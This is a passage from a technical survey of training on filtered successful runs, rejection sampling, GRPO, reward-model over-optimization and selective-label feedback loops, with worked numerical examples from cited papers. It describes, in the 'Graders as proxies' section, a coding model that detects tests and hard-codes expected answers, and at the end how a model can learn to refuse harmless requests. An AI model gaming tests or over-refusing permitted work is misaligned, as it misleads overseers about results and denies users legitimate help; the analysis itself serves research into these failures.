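Using all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve the Decision Transformer on 2048. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem and ran each method only three times, so the results show that luck can matter but not how often it does. ESPER also needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clustering. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER doesn't account for randomness in the rewards and can blend two very different behaviors with the same average return.

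Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a rough guide to when luck matters. Suppose the environment departs from its usual response with probability ε at each step, and a share α of runs reaches the target return. The shortfall from the target is at most ε × (1/α + 2) × H², where H is the number of steps. The danger is greatest when α is about as small as ε, because rare events could then account for most of the runs that reached the target. Repeated rounds of imitation do not always solve the problem. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that a family of methods that includes goal-conditioned imitation gets close to the best policy when the environment is nearly free of randomness. It also proves that in some random environments a tiny change in the odds can cause a sudden jump in performance.

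### Better, best and the wrong target

The two sets of results are compatible because Russo guarantees that the policy gets no worse, while Paster and colleagues' theorem is about reaching the goal every time. The gambling task fits both. The random agent earns exactly 1 in half of its runs, and the agent that imitates those runs earns 1 in 83% of its own. Expected return also improves, from below −0.5 to −0.17, and a second exact round would raise it to 0.3.

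Imitation can do harm when the definition of success doesn't match what the developer wants. Yang and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns a reward of 10, and another has a 1% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. Suppose the old policy chooses each action half the time. The table shows how different filters would change that policy.

| Runs the developer keeps | New share of safe choices | Average return |
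|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 5.5 |
| Only those that earned 100 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Those that earned more than 5 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Each run with a probability of its return ÷ 100 | 91% | 9.2 |

The filter in the last row is what Russo calls a faithful reduction. It turns returns into successes and failures so that the chance of success is proportional to the expected return, which means the guarantee applies to the expected return. A threshold is a proxy for expected return. The threshold of 5 works better than the faithful filter, but the threshold of 100 removes every safe choice.

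Russo's alignment formula covers both cases. Marking the proxy's version of each quantity with a tilde,

A(s, π̃₊) ÷ A(s, π₊) = √(Ĩ(s) ÷ I(s)) × correlation between the true and proxy advantages

The left side is the true gain from imitating proxy successes, divided by the gain from imitating true successes. The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions, and the correlation measures whether it ranks them correctly. In the example, a threshold of 5 gives 1.20 × 1, so the policy gains 20% more than it would with the faithful filter. A threshold of 100 gives 1.22 × (−1). The proxy then separates the actions slightly more sharply but ranks them in the wrong order, so the average return falls by 4.5.

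Russo also works through a bandit with 100 arms. Ninety-nine of them have an average reward of 0.5, with most rewards near 0 or 1. The last, the good arm, averages 0.9, and its rewards are rarely far from that. The old policy picks among all 100 at random. With a threshold of 0.8, the good arm succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%. Imitation therefore raises the good arm's share of choices from 1% to about 3%, compared with 1.8% under the faithful filter. With a threshold of 0.99, the good arm succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 6%. Imitation then moves the policy away from the good arm and toward arms that are worse on average but occasionally produce a very high reward.

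### Text generation and live systems

A language model that writes an answer without using tools faces no outside randomness. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the environment just adds that token to the text. The model samples tokens at random, but that randomness is part of the policy, and training can change it. An answer that passes a fixed check once will pass it again for the same prompt. Paster and colleagues' condition therefore holds automatically, because the environment's next response is already certain and knowing that the answer passed reveals nothing more about it.

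This argument covers only the prompts in the training data. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and the filter will keep those correct guesses. Repeating a correct guess works on the same question, but a habit of guessing will usually fail on new ones. If the developer wants sound reasoning, checking the final answer is only a proxy for it.

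Agents that act on live systems face outside randomness because websites change, servers time out, and other people and programs respond unpredictably. Paster and colleagues give conversation as one example of a random environment, and suggest that other agents will be the largest source of randomness in the real world. Russo's guarantee still holds in random environments if the success label is the true objective, but three problems become more likely.

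Successful runs contain too few setbacks. A state's frequency in the successful runs is its normal frequency multiplied by V(s), the probability of success from that state, and divided by the overall success rate. If an agent usually succeeds half the time but only 10% of the time after a server timeout, timeouts are a fifth as common in the training data as in ordinary runs. A model trained on these runs can't prevent timeouts, so it will meet them as often as before, but it will have seen few examples of how to recover.

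A pass-fail label also doesn't record how bad a failure is. Suppose an agent can update a database quickly, which works 90% of the time and destroys data the other 10%, or carefully, which works 80% of the time and otherwise runs out of time. Neither kind of failure enters the training set, so if the agent starts with an even split, ten rounds of imitation would raise the share of quick updates to 76%. The success rate would rise from 85% to about 88%, but the rate of destroyed data would also rise, from 5% to 7.6%.

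The third problem is missing information. The formula compares actions that the old policy took in the same state, so the model needs access to everything that influenced those choices. Suppose the runs come from engineers who skipped a safety check only when a colleague had told them it was unnecessary. If the record omits those conversations, skipping the check will look safer than it is.

### Graders as proxies

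A test suite or AI grader that sometimes passes bad work is also a proxy, even for plain text generation. Suppose a coding model attempts a real fix 95% of the time, and 60% of those fixes are correct and pass the tests. In the other 5% of attempts, it writes code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. This code is never correct but passes 95% of the time.

| | Share of attempts that game the tests | Pass rate | Truly correct |
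|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 62% | 57% |
| After one round | 8% | 63% | 55% |
| After ten rounds | 84% | 89% | 10% |

The pass rate rises every round, as the theorem guarantees, because the filter selects runs only by whether they pass the tests. The diagnostic based on policy change would not reveal the problem either, since it measures improvement on the proxy.

Repeated rounds of training on successful runs can produce large gains when the check for success is reliable. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had a small language model attempt 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains, kept the solutions that a program confirmed as valid, and trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the number of solved puzzles had roughly tripled in two domains and risen fivefold in the third. The researchers tested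 each version on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

The experiment was meant to imitate what happens when people post a model's better outputs online and a developer trains the next model on text from the web. Users then do the filtering, and whatever leads them to share an output acts as an implicit reward. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could conflict with a model's safety training, and that any bias in the filtering could build up from one version to the next.

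## What filtering removes from agent and reasoning data

When developers discard failed runs, they lose useful data. Hard tasks lose most of their examples, and some lose all of them. Fewer of the remaining runs show an agent recovering from a mistake, because mistakes make failure more likely. Failed runs also contain many correct steps that a model could have learned from. The filter also keeps runs that passed the check by luck or despite faulty reasoning. Russo's theorem doesn't rule out these problems, because it assumes exact imitation in every situation, including those for which the filter left no examples.

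### Hard tasks

Suppose a developer samples eight attempts at every task and keeps the successes. A task that the model solves 80% of the time leaves 6.4 examples on average, and one that it solves 10% of the time leaves 0.8. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the harder kind supplies a ninth of the training data. All eight attempts at a harder task fail with probability 0.9⁸, so 43% of the harder tasks leave no examples. With 32 attempts per task, only about 3% would leave none, but the easier tasks would still have eight times as many examples as the harder ones.

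*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of math solutions from GPT-3.5. Many of its questions come from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The hardest level is the most common in MATH, but in the part of MetaMathQA examined, 51.1% of the questions at that level had no surviving response, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the responses. The paper attributes this to the usual practice of sampling the same number of responses to every question.

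Most hard questions were not out of reach. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small open model, found a correct answer to 90% of a sample of MATH test questions when it had just over 100 attempts at each. Tong and colleagues therefore tried two other sampling rules:

- Uniform: keep sampling until every question has 40 correct responses.
- Prop2Diff: keep sampling until the number of correct responses is proportional to the share of attempts that fail, with 192 for the hardest questions and at least one for every question.

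Both rules stop after a maximum number of attempts. Davis and Recht showed that a method close to the first rule maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate. The table compares models trained on about 590,000 examples from each rule, with scores averaged over six math benchmarks.

| Base model | Equal attempts per question | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
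| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The gains were largest on hard benchmarks. Prop2Diff raised Llama 3 8B's score on MATH from 39.7% to 46.6% but slightly lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems where ordinary sampling loses few questions. The two stronger models gained only about a point on average, perhaps because they had already learned most of what they could from these questions. Guaranteeing just one response to every hard question barely helped on MATH, which suggests that models need many examples of hard problems. Collecting those examples required sampling about 150 million responses.

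Resampling can't help with tasks that the model never solves. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* that a 7-billion-parameter math model nearly always failed on about 18% of the problems in DeepMath, a more recent collection. They made 16 attempts at each problem and still had to drop the problems that the model never answered correctly.

The same loss occurs when agents train other models. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, kept only runs in which an agent measurably improved the model it was training. Their tasks included many difficult math problems, but few runs on them produced an improvement, so little training data remained for AIME, a math competition. When tested with three small models, the agent trained on the filtered runs improved none of them on AIME.

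### Groups that all pass or all fail

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm mentioned earlier, also makes a group of attempts at each task. In the notation of Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, each attempt receives an advantage of

(R − μ) ÷ σ

where R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, R equals μ throughout, so the group provides no signal about what to change. The table shows how often this happens with eight attempts per task.

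| Chance of solving the task | Average successes | Rejection sampling keeps nothing | GRPO gets no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.9 | About 0% | 92% |
| 80% | 6.4 | About 0% | 17% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 43% | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% | 92% |

Both methods lose the hardest tasks, but GRPO also skips the easiest ones, which would otherwise dominate the training data. It also gives more weight to rare successes. If one attempt in eight passes, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, whereas if seven pass, each gets 0.38. A hard task can return later in GRPO training, once the model improves enough to solve it occasionally, but it stays missing from a fixed set of successful runs.

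Some developers apply a similar rule to imitation data. *SWE-Master* (2026) excludes software tasks that the model always solved or always failed. A model trained on the remaining successes resolved 57.8% of test issues, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of all successful runs. Neither training set includes tasks that always failed, because those tasks have no successful runs, so the gain probably comes from replacing the easiest tasks with harder ones.

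### Easy methods crowd out hard ones

Even if hard questions stay in the data, a model can lose the methods they require. Suppose a quick method solves 80% of questions and a careful method solves the other 20%, but the model can't tell which kind of question it faces. At first, it uses the quick method 80% of the time. The table shows the effect of exactly imitating its successes.

| | Use of the quick method | Overall success rate | Success on questions that need the careful method |
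|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 68% | 20% |
| After one round | 94% | 76% | 6% |
| After two rounds | 98% | 79% | 2% |

The overall success rate rises, as Russo's theorem guarantees, while the model almost stops solving the questions that need care.

Bu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They represent reasoning as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each step depends only on the current state. A path is hard if it includes at least one step the model rarely takes. They assume that valid paths the model is more likely to take give the correct answer more often. Under this assumption, they show that rejection sampling fine-tuning, REINFORCE and two other algorithms, including GRPO without a KL penalty, eventually push the probability of every hard path toward zero. The model then becomes nearly unable to solve questions that require a hard path.

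They also ran a small simulation with four layers of two states each. The table shows which paths the model took on the task it was training for.

| Training method | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Reinforcement learning that discards paths the model already favors | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
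| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |

The last two methods preserve hard paths but also result in many more invalid ones. Bu and colleagues caution that their model is too simple to apply directly to large language models. In particular, its next step doesn't depend on the details of the question. A real model that can distinguish questions that need care could learn to use each method where it works, which would weaken the conflict.

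### Recoveries and useful steps in failed runs

Filtering wastes the most data when tasks are long. Suppose a task has five obstacles in a row, and an agent gets past each one half the time. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 get past the first obstacle but only about 31 succeed. Keeping only the successes discards 94% of the examples of how to get past the first obstacle. If later results don't depend on how the agent got past that obstacle, the loss makes learning less precise but doesn't bias it.

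Like the server timeouts discussed earlier, mistakes are rarer in successful runs than in ordinary ones. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of command-line agents, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that training on successes gives a model little practice in diagnosing problems, undoing changes and recovering. *VeriGraph* (2026), a project on data-analysis agents, keeps a small share of runs with mistakes if the agent recovers and reaches an acceptable answer.

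Another approach is to construct recoveries. Deng and colleagues join one or more wrong solutions to a correct one, with a short prompt to reflect after each mistake. They add more wrong solutions when the model fails often and gives many different wrong answers. Training on these joined examples, rather than on the same correct solutions alone, raised the average score of Llama 3 8B on six math benchmarks from 27.9% to 34.0% with 15,000 examples, and from 38.8% to 41.3% with 100,000. The joined examples contain more text, which might explain part of the gain, but the choice of wrong answers also mattered. With the number of wrong solutions held constant, training on varied wrong answers gave a score of 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for repeating the most common ones.

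### Step Rejection Fine-Tuning

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tried to keep the good parts of failed runs without teaching the mistakes. They used SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 runs in which an agent tried to fix software. The usual filter would discard 61% of these runs. The researchers examined 20 runs by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes.

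Their method uses a second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as a critic. It labels each step of a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful, without knowing whether the run succeeded. The model in training then minimizes

Σ w × (−log probability of the step)

where w is 0 for harmful steps and 1 for all others. A harmful step remains in the text that the model reads, so the model can learn how the agent responded to the mistake without learning to repeat it. The critic cost $660 for 5,000 runs.

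The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on different subsets and tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

| Training data | Number of runs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 5,000 | 27.7% |
| Successful runs | 5,000 | 30.9% |
| Both, with no masking | 10,000 | 28.5% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in failed runs | 10,000 | 32.2% |
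| Both, with harmful steps masked in all runs | 10,000 | 29.4% |

Adding unmasked failures to the successes lowered the score by 2.4 points, while adding failures with the harmful steps masked raised it by 1.3 points. The gain over successes alone is less certain than the benefit of masking, because the masked data set has twice as many runs as the successes alone, and models that differed only in their random training seed differed by 1.1 points on average. The models trained with and without the masked failures both solved 45.8% of issues at least once in seven attempts, so the added data seem to have made the model more consistent without widening the range of issues it could solve.

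In a separate test that avoided the difference in size, the researchers trained five models on the same 5,000 failed runs, with and without masking. Masking raised the average from 28.5% to 29.7%, a small but statistically significant improvement.

On 444 steps labelled by people, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, so many bad steps stayed in the training data. Of the steps it marked as harmful, 40% were not. The critic's instructions may also explain why masking successful runs hurt. The critic has to imagine the shortest correct solution and mark wrong turns from that path as harmful, which could penalize sensible exploration and repairs.

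### Lucky passes

Successes on hard tasks, which are rare, are more likely to be lucky than successes on easy ones. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the correct answer, and faulty reasoning gives it 5% of the time. If 80% of attempts at an easy question are sound, about 1% of the correct answers are lucky. If only 2% of attempts at a hard question are sound, 71% are lucky. Sampling until there are 40 correct answers to the hard question would collect about 28 lucky ones. Tong and colleagues checked only final answers, so their remedy for missing hard questions could make this problem worse.

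Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, measured lucky passes among agents doing office, travel, legal and other everyday tasks. A grading model scored each turn of a run from 0 to 1 as

goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking of results)

Wu and colleagues counted a pass as lucky if its average score over all turns was below 0.6, and found that 21.2% of passes were lucky by this measure. In one example, an agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before finding the answer by chance, and its run scored 0.38. They distinguish this from a recovery in which an agent changes its strategy because of what it has learned. But the formula rewards efficiency, so it could also give low scores to slow but sound work.

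They then fine-tuned three models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for high process scores. The table shows how many of 229 tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts, with its average task score in brackets.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Random successes | Successes with high process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26 (0.29) | 34 (0.33) | 44 (0.41) |
| Qwen3 30B | 44 (0.44) | 57 (0.48) | 73 (0.57) |
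| Qwen3-Next 80B | 52 (0.51) | 67 (0.55) | 86 (0.64) |

The pass counts overstate the benefit because a pass required both a good result and a good process score. The task score, which measures only results, also rose by 0.08 to 0.09 compared with random successes.

Gao and colleagues found that outcome and behavior filters worked best together. The behavior filter removed runs with recurring faults, such as changing the training method repeatedly without examining any errors, and the outcome filter removed runs that didn't improve the target model. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 100 means matching the official instruction-tuned version, agents trained with only the behavior filter scored 30.7, those with only the outcome filter scored 26.1, and those with both scored 53.3. The test covered only 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and a single benchmark accounted for more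 than half of the advantage of using both filters over the behavior filter alone.

Some developers now ask a model to read each run in full before deciding whether to keep it. According to the reviewing model's instructions in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), success or failure alone isn't enough to determine a run's value for training.

### Where simple success filtering holds up

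Keeping only the successes works best when the check is reliable, most tasks have several successes, and the model is already competent. For example, *Dockerless* (2026) started with a coding model that could already resolve at least 58.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Training it on all 16,000 runs in a pool did not improve its scores on any of three benchmarks. Training it on the 4,000 runs that a verifier ranked most likely to be correct gave scores of 60.6%, 47.7% and 35.3%, compared with 58.2%, 44.3% and 32.0% for a random 4,000.

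The opposite happened with models that had barely learned to use a command line. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, started from models that solved 2.5% to 4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training on every run gave a score of 12.4%, compared with 6.7% for only completed runs and 5.1% for only successful ones. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, and filtering removed more than half of the data. The check for success may also have been unreliable, because a language model wrote the tests and the researchers didn't generate reference solutions.

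In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that removing failed runs hurt performance more than reducing the number of runs by the same amount. The failed runs covered harder tasks and contained more examples of recovery.

A model's starting ability may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. A model that is still poor at reading files, running commands and responding to errors can learn these skills from a stronger model's failures. In Slinko and colleagues' experiment, training on failed runs alone produced 87% as much improvement as training on successful runs. A model that already has these skills has less to gain from failures and may pick up the mistakes in them.

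With small data sets, quantity can matter more than filtering. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on up to 2,000 runs from a pool in which about half had succeeded. The study measured how well the model predicted an expert's actions, because models of this size solve too few issues for a useful comparison of success rates. With 500 runs, keeping only successes was no better than choosing at random, while doubling the number of runs reduced prediction error by about 13%. Choosing successes with high scores for efficiency and style reduced the error by a further 3.6% at 2,000 runs when the test runs also had high scores on that scale. This advantage disappeared on a more typical set of test runs.

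Filtering can save money even when it doesn't improve accuracy. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested the effect of discarding failed runs that a stronger model had completed. The change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero on both HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. But the filter reduced the amount of training text by 32.5% for HotpotQA and 10.8% for ALFWorld.

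## What optimization does with a reward learned from selected data

A reward model can be accurate on almost every response that raters compared and still steer a policy toward bad ones. The comparisons limit its errors only on responses similar to those in the data, and it extrapolates to all others. Training then pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, including those that score well only because of an error.

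### The best-scoring unlabelled response

Suppose a policy could give 100 kinds of response that nobody has compared, all equally good. The reward model's scores for them contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the largest of 100 averages 2.5, so the best-scoring kind looks about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10 kinds the overestimate would be 1.5, and with 10,000 it would be 3.9.

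The example can also include 100 kinds that raters have compared many times, so that the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1. If these labelled kinds are as good as the others, the top-scoring one looks only 0.25 points better than it is, and it almost never scores highest overall. Even if every labelled kind were truly 2 points better, a gap at which raters would prefer it 88% of the time, an unlabelled kind would still score highest about 70% of the time.

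Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Random errors of equal size everywhere do limited damage. If the true values of the 100 unlabelled kinds varied with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring one would score about 3.5 points above average, and half of that would be real. The policy would still improve, though by less than its score suggests. Optimization makes a policy worse only if the reward model overrates bad responses more than good ones.

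A few overrated responses are enough to mislead optimization. Best-of-n sampling, a simple form of optimization, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model scores ordinary responses correctly, and their true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that one response in 1,000 is of a kind that raters never saw, with a true value of 0 but a score of 5.

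| Responses drawn | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

True quality rises and then falls back to where it started, although the reward model scores 99.9% of responses correctly. An accuracy test on random pairs would barely detect the problem, because only 0.2% of pairs would include an unusual response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, similarly warns that a reward model can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically on some prompts or for a minority of raters.

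### Measurements of over-optimization

Researchers call this pattern over-optimization: the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human labels by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of these to train other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against those models and tracked the score that the stand-in gave. For best-of-n sampling, this "true" reward followed

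R = d × (α − βd), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the original policy. The reward rises, peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in reward mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar formula fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

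In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much the number of comparisons matters. They used a stand-in with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each reward model, they drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt and found the number of responses, n, at which true quality peaked. The height of the peak grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity is only about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height and log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better, but a straight line in M explained only 57%.

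Aouad and colleagues explain this slow growth with a model in which every response has an independent true value. A response that appears in no comparison is then, on average, no better than a response picked at random, so all of the expected gain comes from responses in the data. They prove that the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further cannot raise this limit. Real reward models also learn about responses similar to those in the data, which the independence assumption mostly leaves out.

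### Missing coverage and wrong labels

A reward model can overrate a response because the training comparisons included nothing like it, or because the labels themselves favor the wrong thing. These errors need different remedies.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the original policy's responses can leave the reward model wrong about a later policy's responses. The argument applies when the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Training then produces the best approximation for the responses in the data, which may be a poor one for other responses. For example, suppose longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, but the reward model can only learn a straight-line relationship between length and reward. If the original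 policy writes 100 to 300 words, the reward model will score longer answers higher no matter how many comparisons are added, and the later policy may write 2,000 words.

Random errors in labels tend to cancel as data accumulate. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6% of them were for the response with the lower true reward. The peak still grew roughly as √log M, although the fit was slightly looser. The experiment did not include a consistent preference for the wrong thing, which would not cancel with more data.

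Over-optimization can occur even when a grader labels every response. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions using an AI judge that checked each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Missing labels cannot explain the result, because the training judge graded every answer used in training. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, but a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

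| Cause of the error | More comparisons of old responses | Comparisons of the new policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between raters | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Missing coverage | May not reduce it | Reduce it |
| Raters or judges who consistently favor the wrong thing | Do not reduce it | Do not reduce it |

Experiments that replace human raters with a reward model leave out the last row. Gao and colleagues note that their setup treats the labels as correct by definition, whereas human raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

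### What penalties assume about coverage

Developers usually limit over-optimization with a KL penalty, but policies at the same KL divergence can differ greatly in how much they rely on rare responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the chi-squared divergence measures this reliance directly. With χ² defined as in Russo's theorem,

average error under the new policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × ε

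where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response with probability 1 in 10,000, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points but is otherwise correct. Then ε is only 0.05. If training raises that response's probability to 50%, the average error becomes 2.5 points. χ² is about 2,500, so the formula also gives 2.5. The KL divergence is only 3.9.

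The next table shows how often the best policy under each penalty would give the overrated response, if all other responses score 0. The last row uses scores three times as large, as a unanimity filter with three raters would produce.

| | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.5% | 0.035% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 0.06% |
| β = 1, scores tripled | 99.7% | 0.085% |

Values of β are not comparable between the two penalties, so the results should be compared down each column. A response's probability can grow exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but grows roughly in proportion to it under a chi-squared penalty. A KL penalty is therefore safe only if the comparison data cover every policy that training could plausibly reach. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve true reward at a given divergence, though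 they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

A chi-squared penalty requires less coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that a method combining it with a small KL term can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds that KL does worse in the worst case, but notes that the difference is small when the policy can't move far from the reference model. However, a chi-squared penalty holds back rare good responses as strongly as rare bad ones. If the response in the example really were 5 points better, its probability would still be only 0.035% at β = 1.

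This guarantee also assumes that raters compared responses drawn from the reference model. A developer that drops every comparison about some topic breaks that assumption. If the reference model often writes about that topic, neither penalty discourages such responses, even though the reward model has no labels for them.

Pessimistic scoring gives each response a score near the low end of its plausible range. In the example with 100 unlabelled and 100 labelled kinds of equal quality, subtracting two standard deviations of error leaves the highest-scoring unlabelled kind ahead of the highest-scoring labelled one, at 0.5 against 0.05. Subtracting three puts it behind, at −0.5 against −0.05. The right amount to subtract grows with the number of candidates, and the method works only if developers can tell which scores are uncertain. They can train several reward models and use the lowest score,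 an approach related to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). This assumes that the models' scores differ where labels are missing, but models that all learned to score longer responses higher will make the same mistake.

No method can fully make up for poor coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that every way of choosing among a model's responses will, in some cases, fall short of a good policy by at least a quarter of √C × ε, where C is 1 + χ² for that good policy. The paper's method, which applies a chi-squared penalty when choosing a response, avoids getting worse as n grows. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the paper's method leveled off.

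### When decisions determine the next round's data

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels stay fixed while the policy changes. But a lender or developer often retrains on data that its last model helped to produce, so an early mistake can prevent the collection of the data that would correct it.

The simplest version is the apple tasting problem, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) describes a learner that predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the true label only after predicting 1. Wrong predictions of 0 still count as mistakes, even though the learner gets no feedback on them. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Users notice spam that the filter lets through, but they may not read a real message that it sends to the spam folder.

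Suppose a lender profits from any type of applicant whose default rate is below 15%. It makes 10 trial loans to each new type and stops lending if two or more default. A type with a true default rate of 10% has a 26% chance of failing this trial. If it fails, the lender makes no more loans to that type, so its estimate never changes. A type with a true rate of 30% has a 15% chance of passing, but if it passes, the lender keeps making loans and soon discovers the mistake. After many rounds, most of the remaining errors are overestimates of risk, whereas the error in the first loan example was an underestimate.

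The loop can also affect groups unequally if one group contains more of the kinds of applicant that failed a trial. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that simple solutions do not guarantee fairness over time when only accepted applicants have outcomes.

A learner can escape the loop by accepting some doubtful cases to learn from them. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies when a problem is learnable, meaning that some method's average excess mistakes per case shrink toward zero. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can succeed without randomness on any class of rules that is learnable in the easiest standard setting with full feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the problem to learners that choose which case to consider next, as a developer does when choosing prompts.

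### Refusals as unlabelled cases

When a model refuses a request, nobody learns whether its answer would have been harmless, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose a developer has raters check 20 answers to each kind of request, and trains the model to refuse any kind for which more than 5% of the answers were harmful. If the true rate is 2%, two or more of the 20 will be harmful about 6% of the time. Out of 500 kinds of request with that rate, the model would learn to refuse about 30 by chance. Because it would no longer answer those requests, later rounds would supply no data to correct the estimates.

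Real models rarely refuse a kind of request every time, but a high refusal rate still leaves few comparisons between refusing and answering. If a model refuses 99% of the time and a developer draws two responses to each prompt, only about 2% of pairs contain one refusal and one answer. Nearly all the others contain two refusals. From those pairs, the reward model can learn which refusal is more polite but not whether refusing was right.

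The loop is less complete than in lending because raters can read a request and judge that it deserved an answer, users can complain about a refusal, and another model can provide an example of a harmless answer. Feedback can also discourage refusals, as when Meta's heart reactions led a reward model to penalize some valid ones.

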